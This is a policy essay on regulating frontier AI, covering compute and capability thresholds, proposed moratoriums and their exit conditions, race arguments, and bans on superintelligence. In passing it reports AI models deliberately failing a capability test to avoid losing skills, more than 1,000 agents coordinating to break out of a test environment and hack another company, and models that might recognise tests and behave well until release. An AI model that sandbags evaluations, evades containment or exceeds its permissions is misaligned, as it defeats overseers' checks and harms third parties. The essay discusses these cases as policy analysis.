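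The permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies based on capability rather than compute. The bill defines superintelligence partly by whether a system matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. It includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, so a company couldn't avoid the ban by leaving out a final stage of training. The bill's proposed agency would also monitor models for narrower abilities, such as evading a shutdown command.

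MIRI's draft treaty also defines superintelligence by capability, but its rules apply before anyone has demonstrated that capability. If a developer exceeds the treaty's limits on training compute without permission, the parties must assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, so coverage depends mostly on the compute limits.

A company could keep its model below a capability threshold by testing it badly. It might give the model too little time, leave out tools that customers will have, or use clumsy instructions. It could also train the model to refuse the test tasks, even though users might later get around the refusals. A threshold therefore needs a fixed testing procedure and a tester who doesn't benefit from a low score.

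### Potential for harm

The joint statement doesn't specify an amount of compute or a test. To apply its definition, a developer would have to judge how likely its model was to cause harm, how bad the harm could be and how many people it might affect, and two engineers studying the same model could reach very different answers.

The definition suits the rights groups' concerns. Fraudsters don't necessarily need the largest model, and a fairly small one could help run a surveillance system, so a compute limit would miss both uses. The statement covers models that are "advanced or autonomous", so it could apply to a modest AI agent that acts without supervision.

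But a developer could not be certain that the rule covered its model until a regulator or court had decided. Until then it could argue that its safeguards made severe harm unlikely, or that its terms of service forbade dangerous uses. Depending on how strict the regulator was, the rule might cover most general-purpose models or almost none. The comparison with medicines in the statement that Media Rights Agenda published does not hold here, because a drug company knows that its product is a medicine before anyone decides whether it is safe. The statement's definition would require a judgement about harm just to decide whether the safety rules apply.

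The statement is a political demand, and its signatories ask governments to negotiate the binding text. The EU AI Act offers one way to make such a definition usable. The Act is concerned with systemic risk, meaning serious effects on areas such as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and it treats training compute as evidence of that risk. A company whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is an exception, while the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its number of business users. This gives companies a number to plan around and lets officials correct the result when the threshold misclassifies a model.

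### Company size

Revenue is the easiest thing to measure, because a company can look it up in its accounts. California counts the combined gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, so a business that earns $2 billion can't avoid the $500 million threshold by moving its AI team into a subsidiary with no customers.

The revenue test is meant to spare smaller developers the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. A start-up could raise billions of dollars and train an extremely capable model before it sold anything. In California it would still count as a frontier developer once its training run passed 10^26 operations, but it would have fewer duties than a large frontier developer. A company whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until 2028. A state laboratory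 might have no revenue at all. A developer's size is therefore better used to adjust its duties than as the main test of whether an international agreement covers it.

### Three models under each definition

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 (released in July 2025). The table treats these two models and DeepSeek-V3 as if a company were about to train them today.

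| Rule | 3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | 2 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Depends on potential harm | Depends on potential harm | Depends on potential harm |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outside the pause | Paused | Paused |
| EU AI Act | No presumption, but the Commission could designate it | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk |
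| Aguirre's example | Not registered | Registered | Registered |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| California and New York | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |

Every numerical trigger in the table except MIRI's leaves out DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues considered close to the state of the art in August 2025. Yet all the limits set at 10^25 FLOP would cover GPT-4, which was more than two years old by then. The triggers that leave out DeepSeek-V3 would also leave out two other capable models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

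MIRI's lower limit avoids this problem but would restrict further training of many existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues. People could keep using them, since many developers had published the weights. But no one could add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing model, and a company would need an exemption to train another model at the same scale.

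The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates. If the true figure for GPT-4 were half Epoch AI's estimate, the model would be right at the 10^25 threshold. A regulator would need the company's training records to settle such a case.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues put the reduction at about threefold a year, based on a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues. The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 with a limit of 10^25 FLOP. On this trend, a developer in August 2026 could have matched the ability of a 2024 model at that limit with about a ninth of the compute, or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

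The rate at which AI training becomes more efficient is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
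|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 5.5 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 47 months |
| 3 times (Scher and colleagues) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 4 times (Amodei's guess) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 17 months |

At Amodei's rate, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP at the start would fall below MIRI's much stricter limit in less than two years. These calculations are uncertain because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for dangerous abilities may not fall at the same rate. But even the slowest rate would noticeably weaken a fixed limit within a few years.

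The same trend affects limits on hardware. MIRI's draft would allow people to keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored buildings. With those chips, a training run would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the authors expect few people to attempt an illegal one. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, the allowance would have to shrink to fewer than two chips after two years to give the same protection. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough for the training runs the draft aims to prevent. This is one reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods.

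Fixed limits can also become too broad. As chips improve and prices fall, more companies can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, including companies well behind the frontier. A limit written for a handful of developers could then impose the same duties on dozens, yet miss a developer that builds a comparable model with less compute.

### Changing the limits, or testing instead

Lawmakers can let officials update the limit. Under the American superintelligence bill, the head of the new department would adjust the 10^25 limit every year, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. If the official divided it by three each year, it would fall to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. A new model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 would still be exempt after the first adjustment but covered after the second.

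Other texts make updates slower or less definite. The 2025 evaluation bill would let the responsible secretary propose a new definition, and the European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold. A California state department must recommend updates each year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them. MIRI's draft is the quickest in an emergency. The head of its technical body could change a limit immediately, but the old limit would return after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved the change.

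An annual adjustment works best if progress is smooth, but progress sometimes jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. If a company made a similar discovery just after the yearly review and kept it secret, the official limit could be badly out of date for months before anyone outside noticed.

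Capability thresholds don't become outdated in this way. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is equally dangerous whether it took 10^26 FLOP to train or 10^23. But a test shows only whether a model succeeded under particular conditions. A model may fail because the tester gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools, or succeed because the answers were in its training data.

Some models can even fail tests deliberately. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, gave several models an arithmetic test, along with documents saying that developers would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored above 50%. Some, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then gave wrong answers on purpose. The experiment was artificial, but a legal capability threshold would create much the same incentive, because a high score would lead to restrictions.

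Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, and tests that look for danger directly can miss it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes proposals to combine several measures for this reason. A sensible law could require developers to submit models above a fairly low compute limit for testing, then use the results to decide which models may go further. This would spare most small developers and still give officials notice before a large training run began. It would not catch a developer whose new method was efficient enough to keep its model below the limit.

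## A global moratorium and the conditions for lifting it

The rights groups behind the joint statement of 29 September 2026 want development of powerful models to stop everywhere and restart only after governments have set up the means to supervise it. A law that requires these models to be submitted for testing lets development continue during the testing.

### What the signatories demand

The text that Media Rights Agenda published makes separate demands on governments, companies and investors:

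- Governments should impose an immediate global moratorium on developing, financing and selling frontier AI models, and begin negotiating a binding international agreement.
- AI companies should stop developing, deploying and selling these models at once, and cooperate fully with independent regulators and assessors.
- Investors should pause their financing, disclose how much money they have at stake, and use their influence to make companies stop.

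Governments are to impose the halt first and negotiate a treaty afterwards. Congress could stop American developers and Beijing could stop Chinese ones while diplomats worked out the details. The demand that investors refuse to fund frontier developers is more unusual. Shareholders and lenders can act without waiting for legislation, and the developers depend heavily on their money. But another fund can replace one that refuses, so refusals would have to be very widespread to stop a training run.

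The signatories' demand on companies mentions deployment, but their demand on governments does not. A government could therefore meet the literal demand in full and still let a company run a free chatbot. The omission is probably a drafting mistake, since the signatories' opening sentence covers deployment, but negotiators would have to resolve it.

### Who could certify the five conditions

The halt would last until governments and companies had met five conditions: independent certification, transparency about safety, compulsory due diligence, a ban on uncontrollable capabilities, and strict controls in critical sectors.

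To be certified, a model would have to pass an independent assessment before release, against internationally agreed standards for safety and human rights, and have effective containment and shutdown mechanisms. Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the closest existing body to a suitable assessor. Its annual budget is about eight times its American counterpart's roughly $10 million, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has offered its expertise to AI companies and other countries. But companies can decline the offer, and the agreed standards don't exist yet. The institute plans to publish details of new standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Because it is a security institute, another body might have to assess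 models against the human-rights standards.

Under the transparency condition, companies would disclose their spending on AI development and on safety, as well as serious incidents, known risks, failed tests and what they did about them. Financial auditors could check the spending totals, but there is no accepted definition of safety spending. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can improve both safety and sales, so a company could report all of its cost as safety spending. Incident disclosures are harder to check, because an auditor who receives a list of five incidents can't tell if a sixth is missing. Officials in the EU and California already receive some incident reports under their own laws, but they have no power to check the records of a laboratory in Beijing.

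Due diligence means that a company must look for harms to people and the environment, from its suppliers to its customers, and then prevent or address them. The signatories want civil and criminal liability behind this duty, for executives as well as companies. A lawyer could check whether a country had met the condition by reading its laws, but it is less clear which countries would have to meet it. If all 193 members of the UN had to pass such a law, one country with no AI industry could keep training runs halted worldwide by being slow to legislate. Requiring the law only in the United States and China would let those two governments decide for every country when training could resume.

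The proposed ban covers systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outpace human efforts to contain it. Legislatures could pass the ban, but applying it would require deciding which models it covers, and experts disagree about how far developers can control their existing models. Recursive self-improvement would be especially hard to detect because it happens inside a company's research department, and a regulator who tests only finished products would miss it. The ban would stay in force after the moratorium was lifted.

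Existing bodies are best placed to judge whether the condition on critical sectors, which include health and finance, has been met. Medical regulators and banking supervisors already tell hospitals and banks what they may use, and AI is adding to their work. According to Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says*, large American banks were struggling in October 2026 with AI agents that logged in to customers' accounts with the customers' own details, and JPMorgan announced that it would bar outside agents from those accounts. Poorer countries would find this condition much harder to meet. High-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to a UN official's figures in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

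Someone could certify each condition at least in part, but no existing body could declare all five met and end the halt. In September, 22 political leaders proposed exploring a UN institution that might one day do so, but they neither created an agency nor specified thresholds, according to Hindustan Times. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a framework with independent oversight by November 2027, according to Gestión's *Jefe de la ONU pide crear en el plazo de un año*. Even if governments met his deadline, a halt that began in December 2026 would have to last about a year before anyone could certify a model, and the other conditions could take longer.

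The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, is clearer about who decides. Under its proposed treaty, government AI safety institutes would judge when the risks had become unacceptable, and that finding would trigger a pause (Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*). If the evaluators can't agree, development continues under this treaty but stays frozen under the joint statement. Someone who thinks a mistake could be irreversible should prefer the freeze, but its advocates still need to say who can end it.

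The moratorium could also make its own certification condition hard to meet. Developers can't get a model certified without good containment and shutdown mechanisms, and engineers may need to experiment on capable models to build them. The demand that companies stop development makes no exception for such experiments. A treaty could easily add one, but companies would then have a reason to describe ordinary development as safety research.

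### The six-month letter and the demands that followed

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 was much more modest. It asked AI laboratories only for a public and verifiable six-month pause in training. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). In the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers explained that they did not want to stop other AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

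The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when Fortune (2023) reported on it. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reproduces the text, in which the signatories complained of an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control.

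AI companies kept racing to build more powerful models. Musk announced his own company, xAI, in July 2023, before the six-month pause would have ended, and it later trained Grok 4 with far more compute than GPT-4 had used. Britain published its approach to AI the week the letter appeared, promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation", but hosted an international summit on AI safety that autumn. The letter may have helped bring about the summit, although ChatGPT's popularity had already made ministers pay attention.

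PauseAI wants every member of the UN to sign a treaty establishing the halt. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve new training runs and deployments. A large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of an AI even if the agency considered it safe, and the veto would extend to the instructions or values its developer had given it. AI for Less Suffering quotes that clause. The veto would give small countries some influence over a technology they can't afford to build, but it would also leave a developer unsure whether it could ever use a model that had passed every test. PauseAI also wants no single country to be able to block the treaty, which is hard to reconcile with asking all of them to sign.

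Stop AI demands a permanent halt, so its proposal needs no test for lifting the ban and no body to certify that the test has been met. It also means that no evidence about safety could justify lifting the ban. Companies that hope to restart have a reason to pay for safety research, and a permanent halt would remove that reason.

| Proposal | Duration | Scope | Exit condition | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
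| FLI's letter, March 2023 | At least six months | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | The passage of time | AI laboratories, then governments |
| PauseAI's treaty | Open-ended | New training runs and deployments of powerful AI | An agency's approval, subject to a veto by a coalition of states | All UN member states |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Possibly decades | Training above compute limits, and dangerous research | Evidence that development can proceed safely | A coalition led by the United States and China |
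| Joint statement, September 2026 | Open-ended | Development, deployment, sale and financing of frontier AI | The five conditions | Governments, companies and investors |
| Stop AI's demand | Permanent | Development of AI that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks | None | Governments |

TIME's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* reported in 2024 that many people found PauseAI's plan politically unpalatable, because human-level AI might be far off and current AI can do a lot of good. It quotes Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who compared the debate over existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". His comparison now fails in one respect, because there were no turbojets in 1920, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and harmed another company in July 2026. The incident weakens the case for waiting until human-level AI exists before regulating it, though it doesn't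 show that extinction is near.

### A developer's first day

If a government imposed the joint statement's moratorium and ruled that all of a company's newest models were frontier AI, the company would have to act on the demand addressed to companies. The table shows what it would have to do and which legal questions would remain open.

| Activity | What the company would do | What the law would have to settle |
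|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Stop the chips and save a copy of the unfinished model | Who keeps the copy, and whether small experiments may continue |
| Fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model) | Stop it for every frontier model | Whether engineers may still repair a dangerous fault |
| Deployed models | Switch off public and business access | Whether hospitals and other essential users get time to change over |
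| Sales | Sign no new contracts and suspend existing ones | Who compensates customers who have paid in advance |
| Financing | Take no new investment for frontier AI | Whether a loan for an unfinished data centre counts |

Stopping a training run is technically simple. Engineers already save the weights at regular intervals in case a machine fails, so they can resume from the last copy. This also makes a halt easy to reverse in secret, so inspectors would want to know where every copy is.

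A strict ban on development would also prevent developers from fine-tuning existing models to fix safety problems. If criminals found a way to make a model help them, its developer would normally retrain it to refuse. Under the ban, the developer would have to withdraw the model instead. That might be acceptable for a model on the company's own servers, but it would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

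The biggest shock would come from switching off models that people use every day. FLI's 2023 letter would have left them running, as would the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The rights groups have a reason to go further, since fraudsters already use existing models. But accountants, translators and hospitals may use the same ones, and a government that switched them all off overnight would quickly lose public support. The company would lose most of its revenue in the same week that investors stopped funding it, so within months it might begin dismissing staff, including the safety researchers whose work it would need in order to restart. A gradual withdrawal seems much more workable than the immediate one the signatories demand.

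### Present harms and the risk of extinction

The signatories trace fraud, surveillance and the risk of human extinction to the same source, a few companies that develop AI faster than anyone can make it safe. They don't argue that fraud or surveillance leads to extinction. The first victims lose their savings or an entry-level job, and later harms could be much worse.

Rights advocates asked for moratoriums before most AI companies talked about pacing. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on AI technologies until adequate safeguards existed, as Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies* reported. Her concerns included who gets a job or public services. Her successor, Volker Türk, now also warns of existential risk. In September 2026 he wrote to governments and developers that the race for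 more powerful AI was increasing "existential risks to every aspect of our lives". He wanted them to base their response on human-rights law, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*.

The two concerns are closest in warfare, where people are already dying and the underlying complaint is about a loss of human control. Access Now's *AI Action Summit* includes a joint warning that AI speeds up killing while people rubber-stamp the decisions, and that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent this.

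Other advocates think talk of extinction crowds out everything else. When Britain held its AI safety summit in 2023, civil-society participants asked governments to regulate well-established harms first, including those from software that influences workers' pay and from automated decisions about social benefits (AI Now Institute, *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*). Gabriela Ramos, in *Supervisión global de la IA ya*, makes a similar complaint about the UN Security Council's debate on AI in September 2026. The heads of AI companies spoke, and Yoshua Bengio was the only outside expert. The Council heard nobody from civil society, and nobody from the Global South except member states' representatives. The effects of AI on work and inequality barely came up.

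Senator Bernie Sanders warns about both extinction and AI's other harms. In a December 2026 speech, he listed job losses, privacy and the emotional well-being of children, then said that the future of the human race was an even greater concern (NDTV Profit's *'AI Is A National Emergency'*). ControlAI's leaders, who talk to lawmakers only about extinction, would consider the other issues a distraction.

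Ramos is right that attention is limited, and a Security Council session on superintelligence takes up time that could have gone to wages. Who speaks also affects which remedies governments consider. But the two concerns compete less once lawmakers start writing rules. An independent assessor with full access could check a system for both discriminatory decisions and an ability to evade shutdown. Liability could make a company more careful about both.

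The halt itself fits the one-cause argument less well. Stopping new training runs would slow progress towards superintelligence but do little about fraud committed with models people have already downloaded. Controls in critical sectors would help people sooner, and governments could introduce them without a halt. Making these controls a condition for lifting the halt gives rights groups leverage, since companies that want to resume training would have to support rules they have resisted. But a dispute over AI in banking could then prolong a halt meant mainly to prevent extinction.

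### The rival who keeps going

The best-known objection to a moratorium is that whoever stops hands the lead to a rival. People can accept every warning about superintelligence and still make this objection:

1. A halt costs those who obey it and rewards those who don't. The more developers obey, the more a cheat can gain.
2. A government that refuses to join, or joins and cheats, may also care less about safety. The most dangerous work would then move to the least careful place.
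3. A lost lead could be permanent, because capable AI helps its owners to build the next model and could give them military and economic power.

A partial moratorium might therefore be worse than none. Suppose, with invented figures, that an American company building superintelligence had a 10% chance of losing control of it and a less careful Chinese company had a 20% chance. If only the United States stopped, the danger would arrive later but be twice as large. The objection holds even if Chinese developers aren't actually less careful, because officials in Beijing could make the same calculation with the countries reversed. Both governments would then conclude that they had to continue.

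Employees of the AI companies accept much of this reasoning. The OpenAI engineer Leo Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Gao signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but not all of its signatories expect a coordinated slowdown to work. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed anyway because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

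President Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China one of his main economic and security priorities. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He has also dismissed the risks as a hoax and a sick conspiracy, and told the UN that people had greatly exaggerated them, according to Excélsior's *Países en desarrollo exigen mayor peso en regulación de la IA*. These statements go well beyond the objection about rivals. Fear of losing a dangerous race is a reason to want a reliable agreement with China, but someone who considers the danger a hoax has no reason to stop even if China does.

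### Which replies need China's agreement

Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, answers that the leading powers would endanger themselves too. Armed forces increasingly embed AI in their systems, so a government that won the race could lose control of its own weapons, which no country wants. He is probably right that countries share this interest, but they would still need an agreement. If Americans stopped and a Chinese company later built an uncontrollable superintelligence, Americans would face the same disaster, only later. Hunt wants an international agreement and points out that governments have reached them on contentious issues before.

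Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Such a promise requires no sacrifice until the others agree, and the most important country to persuade is China. It might still be useful if several leaders made the same promise publicly, because each would know that the others were willing in principle.

Even without China's participation, a US law could end the race between American companies, though not the one between countries, because Congress could stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the same day.

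The United States could also pause briefly by itself without falling behind if its companies were far enough ahead. Export controls on chips might make that lead last longer. A one-year lead might be enough for the six-month pause FLI proposed, but estimates of the lead are uncertain, so a government would be taking a risk. The joint statement's halt has no end date, so it would eventually outlast any lead.

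A country can meet some of the five conditions without foreign partners. It can require safety disclosures, make executives liable and restrict its banks' use of AI, and it can apply the same rules to Chinese products sold within its borders. Compliance would cost companies money, but they could keep training new models.

An open-ended halt depends on China. PauseAI acknowledges that countries and companies cannot be expected to sacrifice their competitive advantage alone, and MIRI's draft relies on a coalition of the United States and China. The objection is therefore strong against an indefinite American moratorium but much weaker against an agreement that both countries can verify. Trump's view is also a problem for such an agreement, which needs a willing government in Washington as well as in Beijing.

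### Where governments stood in December 2026

No government had adopted a general moratorium on frontier AI by December 2026. The closest national proposal was the pause in the American bill by Sanders and Greg Casar. It had not become law, and Sanders planned to revive it when the new Congress met in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. American communities have gone further in restricting the data centres that AI needs. By Sanders's count, 46 of the 47 that voted on the question chose to halt or limit new ones. Such votes can make expansion slower and more expensive, but companies can build elsewhere.

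Other governments prefer guardrails. Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, with human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse. None of these requires developers to stop in the meantime. In the Paris Call on AI safety, governments and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft considered ways to pause or shut down individual models, but gave no international authority the power to order this and set no sanctions (Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*). The UN's special summit in Barbados in November was not intended to produce a treaty or binding rules.

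Many poorer countries want a say in the rules, not necessarily a halt. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, told the Security Council that developing countries must not become mere users of technology designed elsewhere. The World Bank estimates that AI could help such countries achieve in ten years what would otherwise take a century, if they quickly improve their electricity supply, internet access and skills. That forecast may well prove too optimistic, but a government would need a very good reason to vote for a moratorium with no end date if it believed the forecast.

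## Prohibiting superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence alone would require much less of those governments than a general moratorium. Hospitals and schools could keep using AI, and developers could keep improving it, as long as nobody built a system that outperformed humans at nearly everything. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers of the best-known call for a ban look forward to a "pro-human AI renaissance" built on ordinary AI tools.

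Supporters of a ban think that no trial could show superintelligence to be safe enough, and that the trial itself might cause a disaster. They therefore don't want regulators to treat it like a new medicine, which can go on sale once it passes safety trials.

### Why a licence would not be enough

The argument for a ban has five premises:

1. Developers may soon be able to build a superintelligence.
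2. It could overpower people if its goals conflicted with theirs.
3. Nobody knows how to give it safe goals or keep it under control.
4. Testing can't make up for that ignorance.
5. A law can single out superintelligence and leave other AI work alone.

Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that most scientists believe AI could become smarter than humans in the very near future, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). That overstates the agreement, because researchers' forecasts differ by decades, and nobody has shown that today's methods lead to superintelligence. But a ban does little harm if nobody can build superintelligence, and legislators have acted ahead of the science before. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos, at a time when nobody could keep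 an embryo alive that long. Members of the House of Lords cited the rule as a precedent for superintelligence in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

A superintelligence would also need the means to overpower people, and intelligence doesn't automatically provide them. It would depend on electricity, chips, money and human helpers, and the most intelligent people seldom run countries. Supporters of a ban answer that software can run in thousands of copies that work together. In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents sent each other tens of thousands of messages and cooperated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A government is much harder to defeat than a test environment, and people did eventually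 stop those agents, but the agents were far from superintelligent.

The sharpest dispute is over control. Yann LeCun regards the incidents of 2026 as engineering failures. On that view, the July break-in happened because OpenAI had isolated its test environment badly. When a bridge collapses, people blame its construction and go on building bridges. LeCun has a good point that the incidents prove little, since better isolation might well have prevented them. But according to Sanders's office, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI escaped human control and hacked other companies. These companies employ some of the best engineers in the world. If they can't reliably contain their current models, it would be rash to expect them to contain a much more capable one at the first attempt. LeCun's diagnosis undermines the claim that control is impossible, but it is compatible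 with a ban that lasts until the engineering is much better.

Testing works well when people can survive a failure. Carmakers can crash a hundred cars and learn from each one, but if a superintelligence escaped during its first serious test, there might be nobody left who could run a second. It might also recognise the test and behave well until its developer released it. The best reply is that developers could raise a model's abilities a little at a time and show that each version is safe before moving on, essentially as Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November. That would catch many problems if more capable models fail in the same ways as weaker ones. Nobody knows whether they do, and earlier results are least useful when a model first becomes able to defeat its testers.

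A ban on superintelligence may be hard to define in practice. Developers mostly aim to build AI that is better at programming or assisting with research, and a dangerous system could emerge from a long series of such welcome improvements. If lawmakers can't identify where in that series a ban should begin, they will either ban useful work or act too late.

Supporters don't have to be certain of any of this. Someone who gave each of the four premises about the technology a 60% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all four are true at about 13%. In a speech carried in Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, Sanders said that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a few decades at 10–20%. These numbers are personal judgements, but they help explain why an objection that only casts doubt on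 one premise rarely changes a supporter's mind.

A ban would also give up whatever good a safe superintelligence might do. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and would rather not gamble, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### The October 2025 statement

In a one-sentence statement, the Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". When the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on the statement, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right. The count on the statement's website has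 since passed 71,000. A statement this short can attract a very mixed group, partly because it leaves the difficult details for others to work out.

The condition on scientific consensus puts the burden of proof on developers. Scientists disagree about how dangerous a superintelligence would be, and under the statement that disagreement is enough to keep the ban in place. The word "will" makes the condition stricter, because researchers could agree that superintelligence *can* be safe but doubt that it *will* be, for instance if they discovered a safe method that careless companies were likely to ignore. Someone would also have to decide whose opinion counts and how much dissent a broad consensus can include. A company and a campaigner would probably disagree about whether the condition had been met if nine in ten specialists were satisfied but Hinton was not.

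"Public buy-in" means support for building superintelligence, so a poll in favour of the ban is evidence that the condition has not been met. The statement doesn't specify which public. A superintelligence built in California could affect people in Nigeria as much as Californians, but a worldwide vote is hard to imagine, and national governments would probably judge support among their own voters.

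The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 would also prohibit superintelligence until much the same two conditions are met. It includes demands about concentrated power and the legal responsibility of AI companies, and calls for a ban on designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human help or resist shutdown. Testers can look for those abilities in existing models, so this ban is easier to turn into law than the one on superintelligence.

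### What polls show about public support

FLI commissioned the most direct poll, of about 2,000 American adults, and published it with the statement. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that 64% agreed with a prohibition and 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. The 64% included both people who wanted no superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe and controllable and people who wanted none ever. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action* also reports the 5% figure.

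A gap of 59 percentage points is too large to attribute to FLI's interest in the result. But few people would object to waiting for proof that something is safe, and it is easy to agree with a proposal when its drawbacks are left out of the question. A more demanding poll would test whether the same people would still support a ban if China had not agreed to one, or if the ban delayed a cancer treatment. Voters also gave AI low priority in David Shor's polling, which suggests that many of them do not hold this opinion strongly.

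Sanders also said in his December speech that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their own communities and 81% believe Congress is doing too little to regulate AI. Neither figure measures support for a ban on superintelligence. Votes on data centres are even weaker evidence of such support. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes counts roughly 45 ballot measures in the November elections and about 33 restrictive ones that passed. That is a lower share than in Sanders's tally, though the two may cover different votes. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and the strain on local infrastructure, so those who opposed data centres may have no view on superintelligence.

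### ControlAI's draft and Alex Sobel's bill

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill that ControlAI had written for the British parliament. The group's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, shows how much legislation it takes to turn a one-sentence demand into law.

The draft doesn't compare AI with human intelligence at all. It defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can overcome or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developing, deploying or operating one would be a crime. Since nobody can safely wait for such a system to appear, the draft also controls three kinds of precursor:

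- Resources that a developer needs to build a superintelligence, beginning with computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their chips and for what.
- Skills that suggest a superintelligence is getting closer. The draft names cyberattacks, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it without meaningful human direction.
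- Accelerants, meaning research goals that would make a superintelligence much easier to build. The only one named is automated AI research, which the draft bans outright.

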